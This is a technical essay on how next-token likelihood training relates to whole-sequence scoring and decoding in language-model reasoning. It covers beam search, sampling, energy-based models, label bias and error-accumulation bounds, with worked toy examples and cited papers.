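# Next-token likelihood training and whole-sequence scoring in language model reasoning

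## Next-token training and whole-sequence scores

A large language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible next piece of a text is, given the text so far. A program can write a whole answer, such as a worked solution to a mathematics or physics problem, by repeatedly picking a piece and appending it. Developers often improve these solutions by training the model further on examples written by people or stronger models. This training goes through each example one piece at a time, but when the model solves a new problem, many methods choose among complete solutions by a single total score. Several papers describe these two practices as mismatched. Working through the arithmetic shows that part of the mismatch is only apparent, while the rest is real but has other causes.

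### Tokens and probabilities

The pieces of text are called tokens, and they include frequent words, fragments of words, digits and punctuation marks. Byte-pair encoding, a common way of choosing them, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, write that the resulting vocabulary for English has on the order of ten thousand tokens. One special token marks the end of the text, so the model assigns a probability to stopping just as it does to any other token.

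At each position the network produces one raw number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities:

$$p(v \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{\exp(u_v)}{\sum_{w} \exp(u_w)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt (the problem to solve), $y_{<t}$ are the solution tokens before position $t$, and $u_v$ is the logit of token $v$. The exponential makes every term positive and the division makes them sum to one, so no token gets a probability of exactly zero or one. The next-token likelihood is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next.

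The chain rule of probability links these local numbers to the text as a whole. For a solution $y$ of $T$ tokens,

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad \log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

This identity is exact, so a model that gives next-token probabilities also gives a probability for every complete text. The sum on the right is the sequence score. Each of its terms is negative, so the score falls with every token added, which causes problems discussed later.

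### What training on demonstrations optimises

A demonstration is a worked solution that serves as a training target. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, give a small one for the question "What is 15% of 80?": the text splits 15% into 10% and 5%, works out 8 and 4, adds them, and states the answer, 12. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes a model that has already learned from a large body of general text and adjusts its parameters $\theta$ to raise the likelihood of such demonstrations. The prompt goes into the network, but only the tokens of the solution $y^*$ count towards the loss:

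$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t}).$$

In teacher forcing, the network receives the demonstration's earlier tokens at every position, never text it has generated itself. Even if the model gives a higher probability to opening the percentage problem by multiplying 80 by 0.15, training does not use that continuation. The next step is still to predict the demonstration's second token, given its first.

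Now compare the loss with the chain rule. The sum of the token losses is exactly $-\log p_\theta(y^* \mid x)$, the negative sequence score of the demonstration. Lowering the one and raising the other are the same operation, so on the training text there is no gap between a "token-level" and a "sequence-level" objective. Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, write both forms of the loss on a single line. Baptista and colleagues prove the corresponding statement for whole distributions. They measure the distance between the true distribution $p$ over texts of length $L$ and the model's distribution $\pi$ by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two agree, and show that it splits into next-token terms:

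$$D(p_{1:L} \,\|\, \pi_{1:L}) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<\ell} \sim p}\; D\big(p(\cdot \mid y_{<\ell}) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid y_{<\ell})\big).$$

Papers often overlook this point. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) writes out the identity, then describes the loss as training a model to predict the next word greedily "without considering the whole sequence". *Supervised Optimism Correction* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts SFT, which it says maximises the likelihood of individual tokens, with search methods that score entire sequences, and calls the difference a critical misalignment. This is wrong as a description of the loss on the demonstrations.

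Both papers identify a real difficulty. Training evaluates only the demonstration, whereas a search also compares alternative solutions. The probabilities of all complete solutions sum to one, so raising the demonstration's probability must lower the combined probability of the others, but the loss does not determine which of them become less likely. A wrong solution may keep a high score simply because no demonstration was relevant to it.

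The prefixes also differ. The expectation in the formula above is over prefixes from the data, but in use the model continues from its own text. Ranzato and colleagues call this discrepancy exposure bias. According to Xiao and Zhu, it harms reasoning because a small slip, or just a different valid approach, puts the model in a state that its training data did not contain, and it has never learned how to recover from there.

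### Getting a solution out of the model

If training maximises the probability of the demonstrations, it seems natural to ask the trained model for its most probable solution,

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} \; p(y \mid x),$$

also called the mode of the distribution. *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (2022) gives just this reason for the popularity of the approach. Checking every candidate is out of the question. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are more possible texts of up to twenty tokens than atoms in the observable universe, as Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, point out. Practical decoders therefore take shortcuts.

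Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step and never revises it:

$$\hat{y}_t = \arg\max_{v} \; p(v \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t}).$$

Greedy decoding takes little compute and always gives the same output for the same prompt. It can miss the most probable sequence, because that sequence may contain a token that is not the most probable one at its position.

Beam search hedges against this by keeping $k$ partial sequences instead of one. If $B_{t-1}$ is the set kept after step $t-1$ and $V$ the vocabulary, then

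$$B_t = \operatorname*{top\text{-}k}_{y_{\le t} \,\in\, B_{t-1} \times V} \; \sum_{s=1}^{t} \log p(y_s \mid x, y_{<s}).$$

Beam search extends each kept sequence with every possible token, ranks the results by their scores so far, and keeps the best $k$. Sequences that have reached the end marker stay in the ranking but are not extended further. In Stahlberg and Byrne's version, the search stops when the top-ranked sequence is complete. Beam search with $k=1$ is greedy decoding, and the amount of computation grows in proportion to $k$. Xiao and Zhu consider a $k$ of two to five usually sufficient for language models.

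Sampling gives up on the maximum and draws each token at random according to its probability, $y_t \sim p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})$. Here the chain rule works in the decoder's favour: Baptista and colleagues note that drawing token by token gives an exact draw from the model's distribution over whole sequences. The mode has no such shortcut. Many systems sharpen the draw by dividing all logits by a temperature $\tau$ before the softmax,

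$$p_\tau(v \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{\exp(u_v/\tau)}{\sum_w \exp(u_w/\tau)}.$$

Low-temperature sampling uses a temperature $\tau$ below 1, which shifts weight towards the likelier tokens in each next-token distribution separately. As $\tau$ approaches zero, it becomes greedy decoding. According to Xiao and Zhu, sampling is now more common than beam search for open-ended text because its outputs are more varied.

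### A four-sequence example

A toy model makes the differences concrete. It has two tokens, a and b, and every solution is two tokens long.

| Sequence | First token | Second token, given the first | Probability | Sequence score (natural log) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | −∞ |
| ab | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 | −0.92 |
| ba | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 | −1.20 |
| bb | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 | −1.20 |

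(A real softmax would give aa a tiny positive probability. Zero keeps the sums clean.)

The training identity holds in this example. If ba is the demonstration, its token losses are $-\ln 0.60 = 0.51$ and $-\ln 0.50 = 0.69$. They add up to 1.20, which is $-\ln 0.30$, the negative log-probability of the whole sequence.

Greedy decoding starts with b, which has a probability of 0.60, compared with 0.40 for a. The two possible next tokens are equally likely, so it ends at ba or bb, each with a probability of 0.30. Beam search of width 2 keeps both a and b after the first step, compares all four continuations at the second, and returns ab, which has a probability of 0.40. Greedy decoding misses this more likely sequence because it commits to the more likely first token. Nothing is wrong with the model's probabilities, and training could have prevented this only by changing them.

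Now suppose that the tokens are steps of a solution, and that ba and bb are two routes to the same final answer while ab leads to a different one. The probability of an answer $z$ is the total over all solutions that reach it:

$$p(z \mid x) = \sum_{y \,:\, \text{answer}(y) = z} p(y \mid x).$$

The answer that ba and bb share has probability 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60, and the answer from ab has 0.40. Beam search returned the less probable answer because it found the most probable sequence, ab. Greedy decoding missed that sequence and got the more probable answer by luck. Worked solutions are especially prone to this effect, since one can usually reorder or reword the steps without changing the result.

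### Search error, model error, and solutions that are probable but wrong

A decoder can return a bad solution because of a search error or a model error. A search error occurs when the decoder fails to find the sequence that the model scores highest, as greedy decoding did above. A model error occurs when the model scores a worse sequence above a better one. Fixing search errors does not fix model errors and may expose them.

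Stahlberg and Byrne showed this in machine translation, which already used the same kind of model and the same decoders. They built a search guaranteed to find the highest-scoring translation. Because scores only fall as a sequence grows, it can discard any partial translation whose score has dropped below that of the best complete one so far. They ran the search on 2,169 sentences from an English–German test set and compared it with the usual decoders. BLEU, in the table below, measures overlap with a human reference translation.

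| Decoder | BLEU | Sentences with a search error | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the model gave its highest score to an empty translation, which contains only the end marker. Even with the beam widened to 100, the search missed the highest-scoring translation for 53.6% of sentences, and these search errors kept the output usable. A larger model from a competition entry did better but still scored the empty translation highest for 25.8% of the sentences.

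An empty output can score higher than a good translation. If a good translation has twenty tokens, each with a probability of 0.7, the whole translation has a probability of about 0.0008. An empty output is more likely than that if the end marker has a probability of 0.001 at the first position. The usual fix is to divide the score by the number of tokens. Stahlberg and Byrne cite several proposed explanations for the underlying problem, including noisy training data and poorly calibrated probabilities, but their experiment does not distinguish between them.

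The third source of trouble is that the score measures how often people write a solution, while the user wants to know whether it is correct. This problem can arise even when the search succeeds and the probabilities are accurate. Suppose the four-sequence model exactly matches how people solve the problem, with 40% writing ab, 30% writing ba and 30% writing bb. The top-scoring sequence, ab, may still give the wrong answer. The term "model error" is best kept for inaccurate probabilities, which better estimation can correct, because this problem requires a different score. Summing the probabilities of all sequences that give the same answer helps only partly, since a common mistake can be more probable than the correct answer.

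Next-token prediction contains no rule that would close this gap. Baptista and colleagues remark that nothing prevents a language model from stating that 2 × 2 = 5; at best the probability is low. They asked a 3-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 model for 473 × 45, and with greedy decoding it answered 21385. Adding suitable guiding text to the prompt changed the probabilities, and the model gave the correct answer, 21285.

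Likelihood and accuracy can also diverge during training. Woodward and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on worked solutions to quantum field theory problems and tested it at intervals on 80 held-out problems. Around step 100, the run began to show signs of overtraining, which would normally be a reason to stop, but average accuracy kept rising through the remaining steps, from 44.6% to 58.4%. This is one run with one group of settings, and the researchers limit the finding to the degree of overtraining they observed. Still, it shows that the loss is a poor proxy for problem-solving ability.

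### Working without a reward model or verifier

The direct way to deal with probable but wrong solutions is to evaluate them with a verifier or a reward model. A verifier is an external check of whether a solution is correct, such as an answer key or a set of unit tests. A reward model is a separately trained model that scores solutions. The main alternative to the methods treated here is reinforcement learning with a verifier. The model generates many solutions, a program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more probable. Woodward and colleagues credit this kind of training with most of the progress in mathematical reasoning so far.

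A method that uses neither judge can still use demonstrations, reference answers, and the model's own probabilities. Marking a generated answer right or wrong by comparing it with a reference answer amounts to using a verifier, but computing the probability the model assigns to the reference after a given line of reasoning does not. Zhang and colleagues' method clearly needs no verifier, since it adds a term to the SFT loss that requires only the demonstrations and the model's logits. Researchers still grade such methods with an answer key to report accuracy, but the methods themselves do not use the grades.

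The restriction matters because automatic checks take a lot of work to build and do not exist for many tasks. To make their physics problems checkable, Woodward and colleagues had to recast each one so that its solution ends in a short Python function. A grader then compares the function's output with a reference, typically on five test inputs and with an absolute tolerance of one millionth. Many tasks in theoretical physics are proofs or derivations and do not fit this format. Xiao and Zhu make the same point about writing an essay or planning a trip, where no formal system can verify the reasoning. Demonstrations are often still available for such tasks, and a language model can assign a probability to any text.

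## Theory: what a perfect next-token model knows about whole sequences

In theory, a next-token model with the right probabilities contains everything that a model of whole sequences contains, including how likely each continuation is after a given token. The difficulty lies in learning such a model and then choosing a decoder for it. In the four-sequence example, greedy decoding missed the most likely sequence even though every probability in the model was right.

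### From whole-sequence scores to next-token logits

Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, compare the usual language model with a kind that scores complete texts. An energy-based model gives each complete solution one number, $R(x, y)$, and turns these numbers into probabilities with a single softmax over all possible solutions:

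$$p_R(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp R(x, y)}{\sum_{y'} \exp R(x, y')}.$$

The network that computes $R$ can read the whole solution at once, in any order. The drawback is the sum in the denominator, which has $n^T$ terms for a vocabulary of $n$ tokens and solutions of length $T$. A next-token model instead computes $T$ sums of $n$ terms each. *Why Energy-Based Models?* (Miranda, 2026) compares the two to paying off the same debt in one enormous payment or in instalments.

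Blondel and colleagues prove that for every energy-based model there is exactly one next-token model that gives the same probability to every solution. To construct it, divide the score $R$ among the tokens, so that $R(x,y) = \sum_t r(s_t, y_t)$, where $s_t$ is the prompt together with the solution tokens before position $t$. This is always possible, since the whole of $R$ can sit on the end marker with zeros everywhere else. The logits of the matching next-token model are then

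$$q(s, y) = r(s, y) + V(s, y), \qquad V(s, y) = \log \sum_{v} \exp q(s \oplus y,\, v).$$

Here $s$ is the text so far, $y$ is a candidate for the next token, and $s \oplus y$ is the text with $y$ appended. The logit $q(s,y)$ is the sum of the token's own share of the score, $r(s,y)$, and a second term, $V(s,y)$. This second term is the log-sum-exp of the logits one step later, meaning the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials. The end marker has no next step, so its $V$ is zero and the calculation can start there and work backwards. Each $V$ contains the logits of the following step, which contain the next $V$. Expanding these terms to the end of the sequence shows that $V(s,y)$ is the logarithm of the combined weight of all possible completions.

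The proof adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in a solution. Each is the token's logit minus the log-sum-exp of all the logits at that position, which is the $V$ belonging to the previous token. Every $V$ except the first therefore cancels, leaving $R(x,y)$ minus the logarithm of the sum of $\exp R$ over all solutions. Dividing $R$ among the tokens differently only adds the same constant to all the logits at a position, so the probabilities don't change.

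In reinforcement learning, the recursion is a case of the soft Bellman equation. The ordinary Bellman equation sets the value of an action equal to its immediate reward plus the value of the best that can follow. The soft version replaces "the best that can follow" with a log-sum-exp over everything that can follow. Solving such equations usually takes repeated approximation, but a text only grows and never returns to an earlier state, so one backward pass is enough. (A training method for beam search, discussed later, also reads logits as values.)

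In the four-sequence example, the sequences aa, ab, ba and bb have weights 0, 40, 30 and 30. $R$ is the logarithm of the weight, and the second token carries the whole score.

| Text so far | Combined weight of completions | Its logarithm, $V$ | Next-token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 40 | 3.69 | a: 0, b: 1 |
| b | 30 + 30 = 60 | 4.09 | a: 0.50, b: 0.50 |
| nothing yet | 40 + 60 = 100 | 4.61 | a: 0.40, b: 0.60 |

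The first token has no score of its own in this example, so its logits, 3.69 for a and 4.09 for b, depend only on the tokens that could follow. The softmax turns them into 0.40 and 0.60, the probabilities in the original table.

The logits already account for future tokens, so greedy decoding does not fail here for lack of lookahead. It fails because likelihood training produces logits that sum over all possible completions, while finding the likeliest sequence requires the weight of the single best one. The best completion after a has weight 40, and the best after b has only 30. If the recursion took a maximum in place of the log-sum-exp, greedy decoding would start with a and return ab.

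### What the equivalence promises about training

The correspondence extends to learning. Blondel and colleagues show that next-token and energy-based models have the same lowest expected loss, whatever the distribution of prompts and solutions, and reach it with the same probabilities. The energy-based loss compares each demonstration with every alternative solution through the sum in the denominator. Teacher forcing never generates an alternative, yet minimizing its loss gives the same probabilities without the exponentially long conversion.

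Blondel and colleagues use this to answer Bachmann and Nagarajan, who argued in 2024 that teacher forcing is inherently myopic and causes planning failures. If the minimum of the loss already includes full lookahead, these failures must come from the difficulty of reaching that minimum.

The argument is sound, but it holds in function space, where the model can be any function. Such a model is in effect a table with an entry for every possible text and next token. If fitted to a finite set of demonstrations, the table would reproduce them but leave the probabilities for every other problem undetermined. The theorem therefore has no bearing on how a model generalises to a new problem, which reasoning requires.

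Real networks also have limited capacity, and the two kinds of model can need different amounts of it. Take a logic puzzle with many true-or-false variables, where a solution assigns a value to each. Checking a complete assignment is quick, so a whole-sequence model can simply score valid assignments zero and the rest minus infinity. The matching next-token model must give "true" as the first value a probability equal to the exact share of valid assignments that begin with it. No known method computes that share efficiently for all such puzzles. Blondel and colleagues acknowledge that $q$ has to combine a local score with a sum over all possible continuations, using only the text so far. They leave open how much harder $q$ is to learn than $R$, and whether thinking traces, the text a model generates before its answer, compensate for the added difficulty.

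For imperfect logits they offer a bound. If $q^\star$ are the exact logits for a given energy-based model and $q$ the learned ones, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions over whole solutions satisfies

$$D\big(p_q \,\|\, p_R\big) \le 2T \max_{s, v} \, \lvert q^\star(s, v) - q(s, v) \rvert,$$

and the same holds with the two distributions exchanged. Logits that are off by at most $\varepsilon$ change a next-token distribution by at most $2\varepsilon$, and the chain rule adds this up over $T$ tokens. For a solution of 1,000 tokens and logits accurate to 0.01, the bound is 20. A divergence that large would mean that the typical solution's probability is off by a factor of several hundred million. The true divergence may be far smaller, but the bound does not guarantee it. A Transformer, the standard language model architecture, can make $\varepsilon$ as small as desired,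 though the existing proof needs internal representations that grow with the vocabulary.

The numerical tests are small so that the sum over all sequences can be computed exactly. One setting has a vocabulary of eight tokens and sequences of length four, which gives 4,096 sequences. The other has four tokens and length eight, which gives 65,536. Blondel and colleagues trained a next-token Transformer and an energy-based Transformer that reads the whole sequence, each with about 3,600 and 77,000 parameters. Both kinds converged to the same minimum, and their loss curves stayed close throughout training. The learned logits also matched after conversion with the recursion, except when the target distribution put nearly all its weight on one sequence. In that case the probabilities agreed but the logits did not, because very different logits can produce almost the same near-certain prediction.

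These runs confirm the mathematics and show that ordinary training can find the minimum in small cases. They do not test learning from a limited set of demonstrations, because the loss included every possible sequence, weighted by its true probability.

### Label bias

An older argument seems to contradict the correspondence. A model is locally normalised if it applies a softmax at every step, and globally normalised if it applies a single softmax to complete sequences. *Conditional Random Fields* (Lafferty, McCallum and Pereira, 2001) studied tagging, where a program labels each item in a sequence, and argued that local normalisation can build in an error, which it named label bias.

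Lafferty and colleagues give the example of a small machine that classifies three letters as "rib" or "rob". After the letter r, it splits its probability about equally between two branches. The "rob" branch has only one way forward. If the next letter is i, that branch should become less likely, but the probabilities leaving any state must sum to one, so the branch passes on everything it received. The letter therefore has no effect, and the word that was slightly more common in training always wins. An observation can change which next state receives the probability, but not the total passed on. Lafferty and colleagues proposed the conditional random field, a globally normalised model in which a step can raise or lower the score of the path leading to it.

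Andor, Alberti and colleagues (2016), in *Globally Normalized Transition-Based Neural Networks*, turn this into a statement about what models can represent, with a proof they credit to Smith and Johnson. Suppose that the only inputs are "a b c", with the correct tags A B C, and "a b e", with the tags A D E. The right tag for b depends on the letter after it. If a locally normalised model must tag each letter before it sees the next, then

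$$p(\text{ABC} \mid \text{abc}) + p(\text{ADE} \mid \text{abe}) \;\le\; p(\text{B} \mid \text{A}, \text{ab}) + p(\text{D} \mid \text{A}, \text{ab}) \;\le\; 1,$$

so it cannot be confident and right on both. A global model under the same restriction can bring both probabilities close to 1, because the third letter can still lower the total score of the wrong path. Letting the local model see one letter ahead fixes this example, but a longer run of b's defeats any fixed amount of lookahead.

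The effect was large in their parsing experiments, which measured the percentage of words attached to the correct head word. Without access to later words, a local model with beam search scored 81.35% and a global one scored 93.60%. When both had access to later words, the local model scored 93.07% and the global one 94.01%.

A language model solving a problem, by contrast, reads the whole prompt before it produces the first token of the solution. The chain rule therefore applies without restriction, and a local model can represent every distribution that a global one can, as Andor and colleagues themselves note. *Global Normalization for Streaming Speech Recognition in a Modular Framework* (2022) makes the same distinction in speech recognition: global normalisation is a remedy for systems that must transcribe while the speaker is still talking, but local and global models should perform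 about equally when they have the full recording and a powerful enough network.

This refutes the claim that next-token models are too weak to represent good whole-sequence judgements, but it does not remove the mechanism that Lafferty and colleagues described. In a language model, too, the combined probability of all solutions that begin with a certain step is fixed once the model has scored that step. If the model overrates a wrong opening, a contradiction ten lines later cannot reduce this total; it can only change how the total is divided among the continuations. A perfect model would give the wrong opening little probability, but a trained model may not. A wrong opening with one highly predictable continuation is especially troublesome, because that single solution keeps nearly all of the opening's probability and scores well in a search.

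Andor and colleagues saw something similar when they shortened sentences by deleting words. With their local model, widening the beam from 1 to 8 raised the share of exactly correct results from 30.5% to 31.2%, but lowered the word-level score from 78.7 to 75.7. Beam search sometimes deleted every word. In one case, the model gave the empty result a probability of 0.16 and the sensible sentence found by greedy decoding only 0.13. The error was therefore in the model, not the search. The global model gave the empty result a probability of less than 0.0001.

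The limit on what local models can represent may explain the sentence-shortening model's failures, because that model saw only a window of the input. The empty translations Stahlberg and Byrne reported look like the same fault, but this limit can't explain them, because translation models read the whole source sentence. Those failures must have come from training or from the limits of a finite network.

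Other work also finds problems beyond the original setting. *An Empirical Investigation of Global and Local Normalization* (2019) accepts that locally and globally normalised models are equally expressive when the network encodes the full input, but argues that inexact decoding introduces a related bias. *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) reports an example of label bias in a language model with no separate input. By the chain rule, a local model could have represented the right distribution there too, so the example is evidence about learned models, not about the limits of next-token factorisation.

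### Which decoder suits which goal

Suppose training has succeeded completely and every next-token probability is exact. Trauger and Tewari (2025), in *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs*, study which decoders then give the best possible output, and find that the answer depends on the loss used to measure errors. Among the losses they consider, the Hamming loss counts the positions where the output differs from the true sequence. The 0–1 loss is 0 if the entire sequence matches and 1 otherwise. The cross-entropy loss measures how closely the distribution of the decoder's outputs matches the true distribution.

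All three differ in the four-sequence example. Suppose the true sequence is drawn at random, with probability 0.40 for ab, 0.30 for ba and 0.30 for bb.

| Decoder | Expected wrong tokens | Chance of matching the whole sequence | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always return bb | 0.70 | 0.30 | infinite |
| Always return ab | 0.90 | 0.40 | infinite |
| Sample from the model | 0.90 | 0.34 | 1.09 |

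To minimise token errors, a decoder must pick the most likely token at each position, averaged over everything that could come before and after. The second token is b with probability 0.70, so the best output is bb. Greedy decoding instead conditions on the tokens already chosen. Picking each position's most likely token can even produce a sequence that never occurs. If abb, bab and bba each have probability one third, b is the most likely token at every position, but bbb has probability zero. In a worked solution, this would amount to combining parts of different arguments.

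Of the two losses, the 0–1 loss is closer to the aim of beam search, because outputting the most likely sequence minimizes its expected value. Trauger and Tewari treat both losses as proxies for retrieving a correct answer, but neither loss sums the probabilities of solutions that share a final answer.

Finding the likeliest sequence can also take exponential time. Trauger and Tewari prove this for any decoder that only queries next-token probabilities. Their hard case gives every token the same probability at every step. Any unexamined branch could contain a slightly likelier sequence, so a decoder must make at least $n^L - 1$ queries for sequences of length $L$ before it can be certain. This is a worst case, and Stahlberg and Byrne's exact search did finish on real translations.

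Practical decoders examine much less. Trauger and Tewari analyse a family of decoders that score all continuations of $K$ tokens, keep the first $T$ tokens of the best one, and repeat. Greedy decoding is the case $K = T = 1$. A decoder in this family returns the most likely sequence only if, at every step, the best $K$-token continuation starts with that sequence's next $T$ tokens. Beam search relaxes this condition, since the beginning of the most likely sequence only has to stay among the best few candidates at each step.

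Looking further ahead does not always help. In a shortened version of one of their counterexamples, the possible sequences are aaa (0.41), abb (0.10), bba (0.24) and bbb (0.25). Greedy decoding starts with a, which has a total probability of 0.51, and ends at aaa, the most likely sequence. A decoder that looks two tokens ahead compares aa (0.41) with bb (0.49), chooses b, and ends at bbb. It correctly identifies bb as the most likely first two tokens, but the probability of bb is split between two sequences, each less likely than aaa.

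To see how often this matters, Trauger and Tewari simulated random Markov chains, in which the next token depends only on the current one. They used vocabularies and sequence lengths of two to eight tokens, with 200 chains for each setting. They compared the decoders' outputs with the best output found by checking every possible sequence, nearly 17 million in the largest case. Even for short sequences and sharply peaked probabilities, decoders that keep one token at a time missed the output with the fewest expected token errors about 10% of the time. They were generally better at finding the most likely sequence.

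The 10% figure is weak evidence about language models, whose vocabularies and solutions are thousands of times larger and whose probabilities are far from random. It also measures how often the output differs from the best one under the loss, not how often the answer is wrong. Markov chains are an easy case because dynamic programming can quickly find their most likely sequence when the decoder knows the structure. A language model's predictions depend on the entire text so far, which rules out this method.

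Sampling minimises the cross-entropy for every distribution because it draws exactly from the model's distribution over sequences. A deterministic decoder gives every sequence but one a probability of zero, so its cross-entropy is infinite unless only one sequence is possible. On the other two losses, a decoder whose randomness sometimes produces a suboptimal output does worse than the best deterministic decoder.

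Trauger and Tewari show that sampling at any temperature other than 1 is faithful only when the distribution is uniform or deterministic. A lower temperature also does not reliably favour the likeliest sequence. At a temperature of 0.5, the four-sequence model starts with *a* only 31% of the time, down from 40%, so the likeliest sequence, *ab*, becomes rarer, while *ba* and *bb* each rise to 35%. The power distribution would make *ab* more common because it sharpens the probabilities of complete sequences rather than individual tokens.

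## Theory: how next-token errors accumulate over a long solution

A trained model's probabilities are never exact, and a long solution offers many chances to go wrong. A common argument puts this into one line of arithmetic. If the model picks a wrong token with probability $\varepsilon$ at every step, its chance of writing $T$ tokens without an error is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^T.$$

If each token independently has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the probability that a 1,000-token solution contains no errors is $0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, call this effect snowballing. In their example, an error rate of 1% gives roughly an 86% chance of at least one error within 200 tokens.

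### Exposure bias and the classical bound

This arithmetic covers only the first error. Exposure bias does its harm after that error, when the model has to continue from its own flawed text instead of text that a demonstrator could have written. Researchers had already studied this problem in imitation learning, where a program learns a task such as driving from recorded demonstrations. A car that drifts towards the edge of the road gets camera views that a careful driver never recorded, so it steers worse and drifts further. Next-token training is a case of behaviour cloning, the simplest imitation method, in which a program learns to predict the demonstrator's next action.

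The classical bound assumes that the learner may lose all reward once it makes an error. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average error rate per step in situations the demonstrator reaches, $T$ the number of steps, and $R$ the largest possible total reward. The learner makes an error somewhere with probability at most $\varepsilon T$, so its expected reward falls short of the demonstrator's by at most $R\,T\,\varepsilon$. If every step can earn one point, $R = T$ and the bound grows with the square of the length. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, credit Ross and Bagnell (2010) with showing that such losses can occur even in an environment with three states. When only the final answer counts, $R = 1$ and the bound grows in proportion to length.

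For reasoning, the 37% figure is often too pessimistic. It counts every departure from one fixed text as an error, although many texts can reach the same answer, as ba and bb did in the four-sequence example. It also assumes that errors are spread evenly over all problems. If the model instead gets 5% of the tokens wrong on one problem in fifty and makes no errors on the others, the average error rate is still 0.1% per token, but 98% of the solutions contain no error. Errors that fall on the same few steps of every solution can make the share of correct solutions lower than 37%. If 998 tokens are always right and the other two each have an independent 50% chance of being wrong, the average error rate is again 0.1%, but only 25% of the solutions are correct.

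The formula also leaves no room for recovery. If the model repairs nine slips in ten, the rate of lasting errors falls to 0.01%, and about 90% of the 1,000-token solutions succeed. Foster and colleagues define recoverability through the largest expected reward that one wrong step can cost when the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. A sign error in the middle of a derivation may cost little by this measure, because a competent person would spot it, while a wrong final answer costs everything. The measure describes the task, not the model. A model that has learned only from flawless demonstrations has seen few corrections, and may fail to fix an error that its demonstrators would fix easily. (Measurements of how far generated text drifts from reference text come later, with training on generated solutions.)

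### When the dependence on length disappears

The snowballing formula keeps the error rate fixed as solutions get longer, which need not happen in likelihood training. Because this training fits a distribution over whole solutions, Foster and colleagues measure the error at that level, with the squared Hellinger distance

$$D_H^2(p, q) = \sum_y \left(\sqrt{p(y)} - \sqrt{q(y)}\right)^2,$$

which is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions that share no solution. Suppose that training picks the model with the highest likelihood from a set $\Pi$ that contains the true distribution $p^*$. With $n$ demonstrations, the chosen model $\hat p$ satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

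$$D_H^2(\hat p, p^*) \le \frac{2 \ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The model's success rate can fall below the demonstrators' by at most $D_H$, and the bound on $D_H$ does not depend on the length of the solutions. With a million candidate models, 10,000 demonstrations and $\delta$ of 1%, the gap is at most about 6 percentage points. This bound and the snowballing formula can both hold only if the error rate per token shrinks as solutions get longer, which is plausible because longer demonstrations also contain more tokens to learn from.

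The proof is simplest when the demonstrator always solves a given problem the same way. Foster and colleagues count solutions with any disagreement between model and demonstrator, rather than counting wrong tokens. The two texts are identical up to the first disagreement, so the probability of a disagreement is the same whether the preceding text comes from the model or the demonstrator. The shift from training prefixes to the model's own text therefore adds nothing to the bound.

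The result assumes that the model class $\Pi$ contains the true distribution and does not grow with solution length. Transformers use the same parameters at every position, which helps with the second condition. With separate parameters for each step, $\ln|\Pi|$ would grow in proportion to length. The total reward must also stay bounded, as it does when only the final answer counts. The standard remedy for exposure bias is to have an expert supply the correct next step for the learner's own partial attempts. Under these conditions, even that remedy has no better guarantee across all model classes.

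Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by training networks to copy expert networks of the same design. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, lengthening the episodes from 50 to 500 steps did not significantly increase the shortfall. But the shortfall did grow with length in a language task, where a small GPT-2 model had to complete sequences of three kinds of brackets so that they closed in the right order. They attribute this to the task becoming harder, because the expert network's weights also grew with length, a sign that it needed a more complex rule. Mathematical solutions are probably more like the bracket task than the walking task, since long solutions tend to belong to hard problems.

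### When the model class cannot fit the data

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, drop the assumption that some model in the class matches the demonstrations exactly. A small network that learns from a much larger one is likely to violate it. They compare the trained model with the best one in the class:

$$D_H^2(\hat p, p^*) \le C \cdot \min_{p \in \Pi} D_H^2(p, p^*) + \text{a term that vanishes as } n \text{ grows}.$$

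For ordinary likelihood training, $C$ can grow in proportion to the length of the solutions, and more data does not reduce it.

A hypothetical class of just two models shows how this can happen. Every problem has one correct solution. Model A gives that solution probability 1 on 99.9% of problems, but on the other 0.1% it gives each correct token probability 0.5. Model B gives the whole correct solution probability 0.61 on every problem.

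| Solution length | Average loss of A | Average loss of B | Model with the lower loss | Its success rate when sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 0.07 | 0.49 | A | 99.9% |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.69 | 0.49 | B | 61% |

A is far better at both lengths, but each of its rare failures adds 0.69 to the loss for every token. In long solutions, these penalties outweigh its success everywhere else, and more demonstrations only make the choice of B more certain.

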